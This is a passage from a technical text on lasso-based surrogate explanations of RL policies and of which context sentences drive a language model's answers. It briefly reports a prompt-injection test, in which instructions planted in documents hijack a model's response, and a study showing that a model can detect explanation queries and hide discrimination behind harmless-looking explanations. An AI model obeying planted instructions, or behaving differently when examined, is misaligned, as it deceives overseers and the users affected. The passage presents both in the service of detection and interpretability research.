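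A surrogate fitted to ordinary play would probably not have settled which object the pixel-based agents used, because the heights of the ball and paddle had a correlation of 0.996. If a target depended linearly on the paddle's height alone, a surrogate using only the ball's height would still reproduce 99.2% of its variance. Surrogates for neural policies usually miss much more than the remaining 0.8%. Adding the ball's previous height would probably account for even that remainder, because the paddle follows the ball with a delay. The noise-free outputs of an exactly linear policy would in principle reveal the right object, but if the policy is curved, the surrogate could select whichever object better compensates for the curvature.

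The tree still described the tree-based agent exactly, since it chose that agent's actions, and it gave the researchers a hypothesis about the other agents. But it couldn't show that a separate network trained on pixels had learned the same shortcut. The altered games provided that evidence, whereas the importance maps for the pixel-based agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which is compatible with either explanation.

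### Later work on shortcuts in Atari games

Blüml and colleagues extended this approach to other games. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 variations, most of which are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In one version of Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a variation of it, and their performance improved in 13 of the games. The deep agents' performance mostly fell. Even IMPALA, which coped best, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

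They conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts, and that only altering the environment can expose this explicitly. The human results make it hard to argue that the variations are simply more difficult. However, a drop in score doesn't identify the input responsible. An agent that fails when the cars stop may have relied on their movement, or it may respond badly to any unfamiliar situation. The Pong case is more convincing because the researchers were testing a particular input and knew which correlation they were breaking.

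*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Pong of a fitted formula that was wrong. Its method is meant to recover a game's rules, not to explain a policy, but it resembles a sparse surrogate in that it searches for short equations that fit recorded play, in this case about 8,000 steps by a human player. The method correctly found the variables that hold the ball's speed. But it also used the ball's vertical speed as the speed of the opponent's paddle, because the two match most of the time. In the true rule, the opponent moves up or down depending on where the ball is. That rule is more complicated, so the method's preference for short equations favoured the wrong one.

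Their formula for Freeway also mistakenly used a memory value that stays at −1 throughout play in place of the constant −1. The formula predicted the cars' positions correctly, but changing that value had no effect on the cars' speed. Dillies and colleagues note that changing the variables during play would let the method find and correct both errors, and they plan to add this.

### The elastic net

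Statisticians have several ways to make selection more dependable when inputs are correlated. The *elastic net* adds a squared penalty to the lasso's absolute one:

λ₁ · Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ½λ₂ · Σⱼ βⱼ²

The absolute part can still set coefficients to zero. The squared part favours spreading weight over similar inputs, because two coefficients of 0.4 have a smaller sum of squares than one of 0.8. With identical laser and sonar readings and λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.2, each gets a coefficient of about 0.36, whatever the order of the columns. This improves on the lasso's arbitrary choice because a reader can see that there are two candidates.

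But equal coefficients do not mean that the policy uses both inputs equally, because the elastic net would give the same result if the network read only the laser. The elastic net can also make a proxy look more important. For the delivery robot at λ₁ = 0.2, the lasso's coefficients are 0.71 for distance, 0.71 for grip and 0.14 for average speed, the proxy. Adding a squared penalty with λ₂ = 0.2 changes them to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.33. Average speed still enters the model first, at λ₁ = 1.2.

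In Pong, an elastic net would probably select both the ball and the opponent's paddle. That would have been a useful warning to anyone who expected only the ball, but the result would have been the same for an agent that tracked the ball and ignored the paddle. The group lasso could also keep the two together if the analyst grouped them beforehand.

### Stability selection

*Stability selection* repeats the lasso on many random subsets of the data, typically half of the observations each time, and counts how often the lasso selects each input. The analyst keeps inputs whose selection rate exceeds a threshold, such as 80%. For a policy, drawing whole episodes makes more sense than drawing single states, because consecutive states are so similar that two random halves of the same episode would contain almost the same information.

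The selection rates can show ambiguity that is not visible in a single fit. If the lasso selects the laser in 55% of the subsets and the sonar in the other 45%, the two inputs are probably substitutes for each other. Applying the 80% threshold alone would discard both, even if distance determined every action. The analyst should therefore check whether inputs with intermediate rates replace one another across subsets, and report those that do as alternatives.

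The check can miss exact duplicates. If the software always favours the first column, the laser's rate will be 100% and the sonar's 0%. Shuffling the columns before each fit would bring both rates close to 50%.

A high selection rate also doesn't mean that the selection is correct. At λ = 0.9, the delivery robot's lasso selects only average speed, which is a proxy for the inputs that the policy uses. With thousands of states in each half, the correlations hardly change from one subset to the next, so the lasso would select average speed almost every time and the inputs that the policy uses almost never. Stability selection helps filter out inputs that are selected because of chance variation between samples, but it can't filter out this proxy because the correlation is present in every sample.

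### Knockoffs

*Knockoffs* are synthetic counterparts against which the real inputs are compared. Before adapting the method, *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives two requirements for a knockoff. It must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real inputs contain, and swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs and knockoffs unchanged. For example, a knockoff of the delivery robot's average speed would have a correlation of 0.6 with distance and with grip, as the real speed does.

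The analyst then fits a lasso, or another model, to the real inputs and the knockoffs together. Each input's score, Wⱼ, is its importance minus its knockoff's importance, with the size of the lasso coefficient serving as the measure of importance. An irrelevant input is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant inputs have large positive ones. To keep the expected share of false selections near a target q, the analyst selects every input with a score of at least τ, where τ is the smallest positive t that satisfies

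(number of inputs with Wⱼ ≤ −t) ≤ q × (number of inputs with Wⱼ ≥ t)

For example, if 30 inputs score above t and 3 score below −t, the estimated share of false selections is 10%. A stricter version adds 1 to the count below −t, which gives a stronger guarantee. With q = 10%, this version must select at least ten inputs or none, which is awkward for a policy that uses only three.

Knockoffs work better than the lasso on the delivery robot example. Average speed, the proxy, and its knockoff both have a covariance of 1.2 with the value difference, so they enter the model together and the proxy's score stays close to zero. Distance has a covariance of 1, and its knockoff's can be as low as about 0.7, so distance gets a clearly positive score. Grip does too. Three inputs are too few for the counting rule to work well, but the scores still separate the proxy from the inputs that matter.

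The method loses this ability as inputs become near-duplicates. Swapping the paddle with its knockoff must preserve the correlation with the ball, so the knockoff has to correlate with the ball as strongly as the paddle does, and then it can't differ much from the paddle. At a correlation of 0.996, the usual symmetric construction gives each knockoff a correlation of at least 0.992 with its original. The agents' real input would hardly outperform its knockoff, and the method would probably select neither object. Exact duplicates count as irrelevant, as they do under Jong and Stone's definition.

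Knockoffs also require a good model of how the inputs are distributed. This is less of a problem for policies than for patient data, because a simulator can supply as many states as the analyst needs. The standard theory also assumes independent observations, which is a more serious problem because each state in a recording depends on the one before.

### Sequential knockoffs for reinforcement learning

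Ma and colleagues developed a version called SEEK for recordings of this kind. It handles dependence over time by dividing the data into K subsets in which observations from the same episode are at least K steps apart. It selects inputs separately in each subset and keeps those selected in at least half of the subsets. It also builds the knockoffs separately for each action, so that an input does not appear relevant merely because it influenced which action was taken.

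Within each subset, SEEK first looks for inputs that predict the immediate reward. It then looks for inputs that predict the next values of those it has found, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. It aims to find the smallest set of inputs that together predict both the reward and their own future values. Like Zhou's reward filter, this would leave out the boat's ripples.

SEEK was tested on two standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, which requires 4 inputs, and landing a spacecraft, which requires 8. Added irrelevant inputs brought the total to between 600 and 1,000. In the results below, the irrelevant inputs changed gradually over time, with each new value depending on the last.

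| Method | Needed inputs found, pole | Needed inputs found, landing | Irrelevant inputs selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Knockoffs, predicting only the reward | 75% | 12% | 0% |
| Knockoffs, predicting the reward and the whole next state | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lasso method of Hao and colleagues | 75% | 38% | 0% |

Predicting the whole next state fails here because each gradually changing input helps predict its own next value. When the added inputs were independent noise at each time step, the same method selected none of them. Choosing inputs well also improved the policies trained afterwards. On the pole task, policies trained on all the inputs earned a total reward of 10 to 15, about a tenth to an eighth of what policies trained on SEEK's selection earned.

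The researchers also applied SEEK to hospital records of sepsis patients, which contained 47 variables. It selected three, two of which measured urine output. A policy trained on these three had an estimated total reward of 0.31, compared with −2.34 for a policy trained on all 47. The lasso method of Hao and colleagues selected three other variables, and a policy trained on those had an estimated reward of −1.26. The rewards were estimated from past records because no patients were treated according to the policies, and there is no list of truly necessary variables to check the selections against.

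These results are strong for the problem that SEEK addresses, but the hundreds of irrelevant inputs it rejected were random series added to the control tasks. None was a proxy like the opponent's paddle, which closely follows a relevant input, so the simulations did not test whether SEEK can choose between two inputs with a correlation of 0.996.

SEEK also finds the inputs a good policy would need, which may not be the ones an existing policy uses. To explain an existing policy, an analyst could replace the reward with the policy's value difference and stop after the first round. Later rounds would be unnecessary because the policy computes its value difference from the current observation alone. They could also be misleading, since they would add inputs that only help predict future values of the inputs the policy uses.

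In ordinary Pong recordings, the opponent's paddle almost always moves with the ball, so even this adapted version would have trouble separating the two. An analyst could responsibly report only that the agent relies on the ball, the opponent's paddle or both. To narrow this down, the analyst needs states in which the two are far apart. The game almost never produces such states, so the analyst has to create them by changing one input independently of the other.

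## Randomising the inputs

A policy network returns an output for any list of numbers of the right length, even if those numbers have never occurred together. An analyst can therefore choose the states for the surrogate so that the inputs are uncorrelated. The simplest way is *independent resampling*:

1. Put the recorded states in a table, with one row per state and one column per input.
2. Shuffle each column separately.
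3. Query the policy on every new row.
4. Fit the lasso to the new rows and outputs.

Shuffling keeps each input's distribution but makes the input independent of the others. The delivery robot's value difference is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is distance and x₂ is grip. In the recording, the proxy x₃, average speed, has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. After shuffling, the value difference has a covariance of 1 with distance, 1 with grip and 0 with average speed. The lasso then gives distance and grip a coefficient of 1 − λ each and leaves out average speed at every λ. At λ = 0.9, it selects only distance and grip, the two inputs that the policy uses, whereas on the recorded states it selected only average speed.

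Shuffling works for nonlinear policies too. If a policy ignores an input, its output depends only on the other inputs, and shuffling makes those independent of the ignored one. Any remaining correlation is due to chance and shrinks with more queries. One example is the policy whose value difference jumps from −1 to 1 when distance passes its average, in a robot with a warning light that comes on at the same point. The lasso selected the light when it was fitted to the recorded states. With shuffled states, the lasso no longer selects the light, and distance has a least-squares coefficient of about 0.8.

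Shuffling can also separate exact duplicates. The shuffled data give the laser and sonar coefficients of 1 and 0 if the network uses only the laser, and 0.5 and 0.5 if it averages the two. However, the protection covers only inputs that the policy does not use, so an input that it does use can still have a coefficient of zero if its effect changes direction.

### Impossible states

Shuffled rows can describe impossible situations. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values makes pregnant men as common as pregnant women in the data given to the model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

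For the delivery robot, the average speed at a given distance and grip is 0.6(x₁ + x₂). If the inputs are normally distributed, the speed is more than three standard deviations from this average in about 0.3% of recorded states and about 23% of shuffled ones. The network's outputs were adjusted only for states that came up during training, so its outputs in other states may not make sense.

Hooker and Mentch showed that shuffling an input can make it look important even when it has no effect on the target. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 points with two inputs. The target was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect, but the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, the predictions also varied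 with x₂, because each tree there averages points from one end of the data or the other. Shuffling x₂ moved many points into those corners and so made x₂ look important. When 100 neural networks were trained on such data, their predictions differed more from one another farther from the data.

In a larger simulation with ten inputs, x₁ to x₅ had equal effects on the target, but x₁ and x₂ were correlated at 0.9. Shuffling one input at a time ranked x₁ and x₂ above the other three for both forests and neural networks, and often above an input with a 20% larger coefficient. Linear models kept the correct order because their slopes are the same everywhere, so the impossible states created by shuffling don't distort the ranking.

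In these experiments, a measure is judged against the formula that generated the data, and by that standard the results are wrong. They are more accurate as a description of the forests, which did respond to x₂ in the empty corners. Someone explaining a policy wants to know what the network does, so the problem for them is that shuffling may reveal a response that never affects the policy's normal behaviour.

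Suppose the delivery robot's value difference is x₁ + x₂ while average speed is within three standard deviations of its usual value. Above that range, an extra term adds one point for each further unit of average speed, and below it, the term subtracts points at the same rate. The extra term is active in about 0.3% of recorded states. With shuffled states, it gives average speed a least-squares coefficient of about 0.23, so the lasso selects average speed at any λ below that. An engineer preparing for a stuck speed sensor would want to know about this term, because a faulty sensor could produce such combinations of inputs, but it would distract an engineer explaining last month's braking.

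### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about the same issue in work on Shapley values, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the two positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the *interventional* version, which breaks the links between inputs. They argue that the *conditional* version, which keeps those links, confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version evaluates the model at points that never occur in real data, which can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large contributions.

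In the delivery robot example, the value difference is 2 when distance, grip and average speed are all one standard deviation above average. For this state, the interventional version assigns 1 point each to distance and grip and none to average speed. If the inputs are normally distributed, the conditional version assigns about 0.74 each to distance and grip and about 0.53 to average speed. Learning that the robot has been moving fast raises the expected value difference from 0 to 1.2, but changing its average speed would not change the robot's action.

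*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), like Chen and colleagues, recommends the interventional version for explaining a model. But Chen and colleagues also describe a case where the conditional version is useful. A lender may deliberately leave a sensitive attribute out of a model that then relies on close substitutes for it. The conditional version can reveal this reliance by giving the missing attribute some credit, although a simple check of correlations could also reveal it.

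The interventional version is suited to finding the inputs that a policy relies on. The objection about impossible states still matters when choosing which changes to try. To address it, an analyst can change one input at a time, hold the others fixed, and use only values that are plausible alongside them. This gives no credit to proxies, because a policy that ignores an input will return exactly the same output after every such change.

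### Staying within plausible states

One compromise is to shuffle the columns and then discard implausible rows. For the delivery robot, discarding every row in which average speed is more than three standard deviations from its usual value has these effects:

| States used | Correlation of average speed with distance | Irrepresentable total for average speed | States beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
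| Recorded | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.3% |
| Shuffled | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| Shuffled, then filtered | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0% |

Some correlation returns, but the total in the irrepresentable condition is now below 1, and the lasso leaves out average speed at every λ. The filter also removes the states in which the extra term was active. It helps much less when inputs are near-duplicates. In Pong, where the ball and the paddle have a correlation of 0.996, a similar filter would discard about 85% of the shuffled rows, and the correlation in the rest would still be about 0.98.

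*Conditional sampling* replaces an input with a value drawn from its distribution given the other inputs. In a standard method described by Borgonovo and colleagues, the analyst predicts the input from the others, shuffles the prediction errors and adds them back to the predictions. This can still produce impossible values, as it did in their example of two inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95. They therefore first convert each input to a normal scale, shuffle the errors there and convert the result back, which kept the new points within the range of the original ones. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the rescaled inputs are jointly normal. This condition may not hold for a policy whose inputs include warning lights or have hard limits.

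Conditional sampling can barely vary an input that the other inputs nearly determine. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model, the resulting importance is proportional to the squared coefficient times the variance that remains when the other inputs are known. For the delivery robot's distance, 44% of the variance remains. For the paddle in Pong, only 0.8% would remain even if the ball's height were the only other input known, so an agent that relied entirely on the paddle would appear to barely use it. Hooker and Mentch suggest dividing by the remaining variance, but this correction is exact only for linear models.

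A more cautious approach is to make only small changes. One method from Borgonovo and colleagues divides an input's range into intervals and moves each recorded state only to the two ends of its own interval. This keeps the queries close to real states but can miss the model's behaviour further away. Hooker and Mentch point out that, under such local methods, a model with a threshold far from all observed data will seem not to respond to the input.

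Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing an input and retraining the model. In their data on hourly bike rentals, temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in a trained model but low when they retrained the model after shuffling, probably because other inputs could take its place. Retraining therefore helps to show whether a good policy would need an input, but not whether the existing policy relies on it.

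With a simulator, the analyst can randomise the situation instead of the observation. For example, the analyst can place an obstacle at a random distance on a random floor, start the robot at a random speed and let the simulator calculate every sensor reading, so that the readings are consistent with one another. Chen and colleagues similarly propose expressing a model in terms of independent underlying factors, which an analyst could vary without creating unrealistic inputs.

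Resetting the simulator removes correlations caused by the policy's behaviour, such as slowing down near obstacles, but not those caused by the simulated physics. For example, laser and sonar readings will still agree after every reset unless the analyst simulates a faulty sensor. In Pong, breaking the correlation between the ball and the paddle required overwriting the game's memory.

### Policies with memory

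Some policies also use earlier observations, either by receiving several at once or by carrying an internal memory from step to step. Shuffling the current observation leaves the real history in that memory, so the network receives conflicting information about the situation.

Suppose a robot's decision depends on the average of its last ten distance readings, with a coefficient of 1. If the analyst randomises only the latest reading, the surrogate's coefficient for distance will be 0.1, because the other nine readings still come from the recording. Randomising all ten readings separately would recover the full effect in this case, but the obstacle would appear to jump back and forth, and a network that estimates speed from successive distances could respond strangely.

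Replacing an input's whole history with a stretch from another episode is usually better. The replacement is at least a realistic series, although it may not match the other inputs. The analyst then has to run the network through the altered sequence from the start so that its memory reflects the change. If the robot is acting in a simulator, its new actions will alter later observations, and the result will combine the input's direct effect with the effects of those altered observations. Feeding the network the altered recording without carrying out its actions isolates the direct effect.

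### LIME

LIME uses artificial queries to build a sparse surrogate for a single decision. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed how it works on tables of numbers in two papers, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). By default, it takes these steps:

1. Divide each input's range into four bins, with a quarter of the reference data in each.
2. Create artificial states by picking a bin at random for each input and then a value within that bin.
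3. Query the model on each artificial state.
4. Replace each input with 1 if it falls in the same bin as in the state to be explained, and 0 otherwise.
5. Give more weight to artificial states that share more bins with that state. A number called the *bandwidth* sets how quickly the weight falls.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression to the zeros and ones, and report the largest coefficients.

The regression uses a ridge penalty by default, but users can choose the lasso. Step 2 randomises each input separately, which is a form of independent resampling. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the artificial states don't preserve even strong correlations between inputs.

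The original robot brakes at d = 0.5 and v = 1.2, where the value difference is −0.1. Distance is in its third bin and speed is in its top bin. With a very large bandwidth, all artificial states count equally, and an input's coefficient is 4/3 times the difference between the average output when the input stays in its bin and the overall average. If the values are normally distributed, the coefficients are about 0.43 for distance, −0.85 for speed and 0 for battery and temperature.

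LIME correctly identifies high speed as the reason for braking. Its coefficients measure the effect of an input being in its present bin instead of elsewhere. They are not slopes, since a unit of distance changes the value difference twice as much as a unit of speed.

### When LIME's coefficients vanish

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the true coefficient, and an unused input gets a coefficient of zero apart from sampling noise. The constant of proportionality differs between inputs and depends on the bins and the bandwidth. In one test with the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight unused inputs, LIME gave x₁ and x₂ coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their true effects were equally strong.

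The constant can also be zero. When the analysts changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 in the same test, the second input disappeared from the explanation. The reason is easiest to see with the weights in their first paper, which are based on the ordinary distance between states. As the bandwidth shrinks, the weighted average of an input moves from the input's overall mean towards its value in the state being explained. If the weighted average reaches the exact middle of the bin, the average inside the bin equals the average outside, and the coefficient is zero.

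The bin for the robot's distance runs from 0 to about 0.67, and its middle is about 0.34. The weighted average is 0.5/(1 + ν²), where ν is the bandwidth. At ν ≈ 0.69 this average equals the bin's middle, so the coefficient is zero. LIME would then attribute the robot's braking to speed alone, although distance has the largest coefficient in the value difference.

A very small bandwidth causes a different failure. Almost all the weight falls on artificial states that share every bin with the state being explained, so the columns of zeros and ones give the regression almost no variation to fit. Gaudel et al. (2022) observed this in *s-LIME* with a random forest trained on wine data. At a bandwidth of 0.1 (LIME's default was 0.75), all of LIME's coefficients were zero.

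For a policy with numerical inputs, leaving out the bins is probably best. The analyst can add random changes to the inputs around the chosen state, query the value difference and fit the lasso to the changes. Before any shrinkage, this recovers coefficients of 1 and −0.5 for the robot, however large the changes are. For a curved policy, the size of the changes determines how much of the curve the surrogate averages over, so the analyst should report that size.

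The artificial states can still be unlike anything in real data, and a model's designer can exploit this. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can detect LIME's artificial queries and respond to them differently, so that it discriminates against real people while its explanations point to harmless inputs. A trained policy is unlikely to have been designed to do this, but its outputs in unfamiliar states can differ from its normal behaviour for the reasons Hooker and Mentch describe. Measuring the surrogate's fidelity on recorded states as well as artificial ones would help detect this.

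### ContextCite

Language models often answer a question from documents supplied with it, called the *context*. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, use a lasso surrogate to find which parts of the context led a model to give a particular response. The inputs are now passages of text, usually sentences, and each is either present or absent:

1. Delete a random subset of the sentences, with each sentence having an even chance of staying.
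2. Calculate the probability p that the model would give its original response with only the remaining sentences.
3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), its *logit*.
4. Repeat this for several random subsets.
5. Fit a lasso that predicts the logit from which sentences were present.

Each sentence's coefficient is its score, and a high score means that the sentence made the response more likely. The score doesn't measure whether the response was correct or earned a reward, because the surrogate is fitted to the response's probability rather than its value. In policy terms, the surrogate approximates the log-odds of the chosen action against all the alternatives together.

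The method needs few queries. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 random subsets of a context with 98 sentences. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution with fewer observations than inputs, but a sparse linear model suited this example because two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects. They found that, in general, only a handful of sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when deleted.

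Random deletion helps the lasso exploit this sparsity. Because each sentence is deleted independently, the columns are correlated only by chance. The number of subsets needed then grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: two of question answering and one of news summaries. They used two measures:

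- The *top-k drop* is the fall in the log-probability of the response when the k highest-scoring sentences are deleted. A larger drop means that the method found more influential sentences.
- The *linear datamodeling score* covers random deletions. It adds up the scores of the sentences that remain after each deletion, then compares the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the actual probabilities. A perfect match scores 1.

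With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included deleting one sentence at a time, measuring gradients and comparing the meanings of the sentence and the response. Averaging the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each earlier word, worked nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. Using more subsets improved ContextCite further. Its main disadvantage is that 32 subsets take about 32 times as much computation as generating the response.

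The researchers also planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, though some test sets had only about 20 cases. In one exception, the planted text was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about a town in New York, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so the surrogate had found a real cause that the researchers did not expect.

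### Repeated and dependent passages

Deleting sentences can create misleading contexts, just as shuffling can create impossible states. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. Any change in the response then reflects both the missing fact about where Charlie lives and the altered fact about who visits San Francisco.

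They also expect the linear surrogate to fail when several sentences contain the same information. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the logit falls by 8 only if both are missing. A method that deletes one sentence at a time would give both a score of zero. Random subsets do better, because each sentence adds 8 when the other is absent, which is half the time, and nothing when it is present. Without shrinkage, each sentence therefore gets a coefficient of 4.

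The two coefficients identify the sentences but not how they work together. They imply that deleting either sentence alone would lower the logit by 4, when doing so would leave it unchanged. With five copies of the fact, each coefficient would be only 0.5, and a strict penalty could set all five to zero even though the response depends on that fact. Adding a term for each pair of sentences would capture the case of two copies, but a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, so the fit would need more queries. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside some random deletions to check whether the linear surrogate predicts their effects.

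### Learning one surrogate for many responses

ContextCite has to start again with every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce this cost with a method called AT2. A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that each determine in their own way how much to draw on earlier words. Simply averaging their weights was unreliable, but some heads may be much better guides than others. AT2 therefore learns one coefficient for each head and calculates a passage's score as

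score = Σ (coefficient of head) × (attention from the response to the passage by that head)

To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, deleting passages at random each time, for about 64,000 runs in total. They chose the coefficients that maximised the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining passages and the logit of the response's probability. The target is still the response's probability, but the coefficients now belong to parts of the network and apply to any new text.

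AT2 performed about as well as separate surrogates that used many deletions per response. Once trained, it needs no deletions and scores a new response in less than half the time of a single model run. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. The researchers also used the scores to remove less important passages before asking a model to answer again. On a dataset whose questions require information from two documents, this improved the answers more than selecting passages with a 32-deletion surrogate did.

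AT2 is faster than ContextCite, but it requires access to the model's attention weights, whereas ContextCite needs only the probabilities of the model's responses. AT2 also has no lasso step to set the scores of unhelpful passages to exactly zero, so the user has to decide how many passages to keep. Like ContextCite, AT2 adds up a separate score for each passage, so it cannot represent a fact that matters only when every copy of it is missing.

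## When the policy is nonlinear

A linear surrogate gives each input one coefficient. If the policy's response to an input changes from state to state, that single number summarises many different responses. The coefficient can be zero even for an input that determines every action. In some recordings, the lasso gives all the weight to an input that the policy never reads.

### Coefficients as average slopes

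For normally distributed inputs, the least-squares coefficient of an input equals the average slope of the target with respect to that input. Suppose the target is g(x), where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient is then the average of x·g(x). The normal density φ(x) = exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) has the slope φ′(x) = −xφ(x), so

E[x·g(x)] = ∫ x·g(x)·φ(x) dx = −∫ g(x)·φ′(x) dx = ∫ g′(x)·φ(x) dx = E[g′(x)]

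This result is Stein's lemma. The third equality is integration by parts, which works as long as g(x)φ(x) approaches zero as x goes to ±∞. With several independent inputs, we apply the same steps to each input while holding the others fixed, then average over the others. The result also holds for correlated inputs if they are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is normal.

The original robot's value difference, d − 0.5v, has the same slopes everywhere, so averaging them doesn't change them. If the value difference were d³, its slope would be 3d². The coefficient would be the average slope, 3, even though the slope is zero at the average distance.

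A sudden jump of size J at the point c also adds J·φ(c) to the coefficient. Suppose the robot's value difference drops by 2 when the floor tilts more than two standard deviations above average. The coefficient of tilt is then −2 × 0.054, or about −0.11, so the lasso removes tilt at λ = 0.2. Like the bumper switch, tilt has a large effect in a small share of states.

If the policy ignores an input, its slope with respect to that input is zero everywhere. When the inputs are jointly normal, the ignored input's least-squares coefficient is therefore zero, however curved the policy is. The lasso can still give such an input a nonzero coefficient when λ is positive, as it did with the delivery robot's average speed.

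### Effects that cancel

Suppose a robot's value difference is 1 − t², where t is temperature. The robot goes in moderate temperatures, about 68% of the time, and brakes when it is very hot or very cold. The slope is −2t, which averages zero, so temperature gets a coefficient of zero at every λ. The coefficient is also zero for any other distribution of t that is symmetric around zero.

The coefficient also depends on when the engineer records the data. In a summer recording with the same spread but an average temperature of t = 1, the average slope is −2. In a winter recording with an average of t = −1, it is 2. Although the policy is the same, an engineer with the summer data would correctly report that heat makes the robot brake in that season, and one with the winter data would correctly report that heat makes it go.

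The slopes of a product cancel in the same way. For example, a vehicle that can drive forwards or backwards steers left or right around an obstacle. Its value difference is x₁x₂, where x₁ is how far the obstacle lies to the right and x₂ is speed, which is negative in reverse. The slope is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂. Both slopes average zero, so a linear surrogate omits both inputs, even though they are the only two the policy depends on. This holds even if the inputs are correlated, as long as they are jointly normal.

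An analyst would notice these two failures, because the surrogates reproduce none of the variance. A mixed policy is more deceptive. If the value difference is

d − 0.5v + 0.3(1 − t²)

the best linear surrogate is d − 0.5v, which reproduces about 87% of the variance. But when temperature is three standard deviations from average, it lowers the value difference by 2.4, as much as a fall of 2.4 standard deviations in distance.

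The screening step in AlphaPortfolio would help here because it averages the absolute slopes. In the mixed example, temperature's average absolute slope is about 0.48, nearly as large as speed's 0.5. Recording more states, shuffling the inputs, and refitting without a penalty do not help.

### Policies built on one weighted sum

Some nonlinear policies cause no such trouble. Suppose the target is f(z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … is a single weighted sum of the inputs. Its slope with respect to input j is f′(z)·wⱼ, so for jointly normal inputs the least-squares coefficient is

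bⱼ = c·wⱼ, where c = E[f′(z)]

Each fitted coefficient is the true one multiplied by the same factor c, so the ratios between coefficients are correct and inputs the policy doesn't use get zero. This is why a linear fit to the robot's yes-or-no action gave 0.36 for distance and −0.18 for speed, the same ratio as the true 1 and −0.5.

Statisticians call this a *single-index model*. Brillinger proved a version of the result in the early 1980s, and Li and Duan extended it in 1989. Their proofs require that, among states with the same z, the average of every input is a linear function of z, which is a weaker condition than normality.

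Neykov, Liu and Cai (2015), in *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models*, showed when the lasso also selects the right inputs. Apart from some technical assumptions, their conditions are:

- The inputs are jointly normal.
- The factor c is not zero.
- A strict version of the irrepresentable condition holds. If one regresses any irrelevant input on the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than 1.
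- Every relevant weight is large enough compared with λ.
- The number of states is a large enough multiple of s·log(p − s), where p is the number of inputs and s is the number of relevant ones.

The last condition is easy to meet when an analyst can query the policy freely. With five relevant inputs, s·log(p − s) is about 19 if there are 50 inputs in total and 31 if there are 500. Neykov and colleagues also proved that, for one class of these models, no method can reliably find the relevant inputs with fewer states than some fixed multiple of this quantity.

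The irrepresentable condition is stricter. The lasso uses only the variances and covariances of the data, so when the inputs are jointly normal and there are many states, it treats f(z) just like the linear target cz. If the delivery robot's value difference passed through a curve that levels off at both ends, the lasso would still add the robot's average speed to the surrogate first, even though the policy ignores it.

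Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, studied a constrained version of the lasso in this setting. According to Neykov and colleagues, this version estimates the weights accurately as the data grow, but accurate estimates don't guarantee correct selection. An irrelevant input with a coefficient of 0.001 hardly affects accuracy, but it is still selected.

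The factor c is never zero if f always rises or always falls, as logistic curves and many others do. It is zero for the policy that brakes in both heat and cold. Transforming the output can sometimes help when c is zero. Neykov and colleagues show that a suitable transformation exists exactly when the average of z differs between states with different outputs. For example, the target z³ − 3z has an average slope of 3 − 3 = 0, but it exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2. Replacing the target with 1 when it exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise gives a new target that has a correlation of 0.36 with z. No transformation works for z², because an output of 4 is equally likely to come from z = 2 and z = −2.

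A neural policy usually combines many weighted sums, one for each unit in its first hidden layer, and an input can raise the output through some of them while lowering it through others. The single-index result therefore applies mainly to policies that are close to a single weighted sum passed through a curve, and only when the recorded inputs are roughly normally distributed.

### A step and an unread warning light

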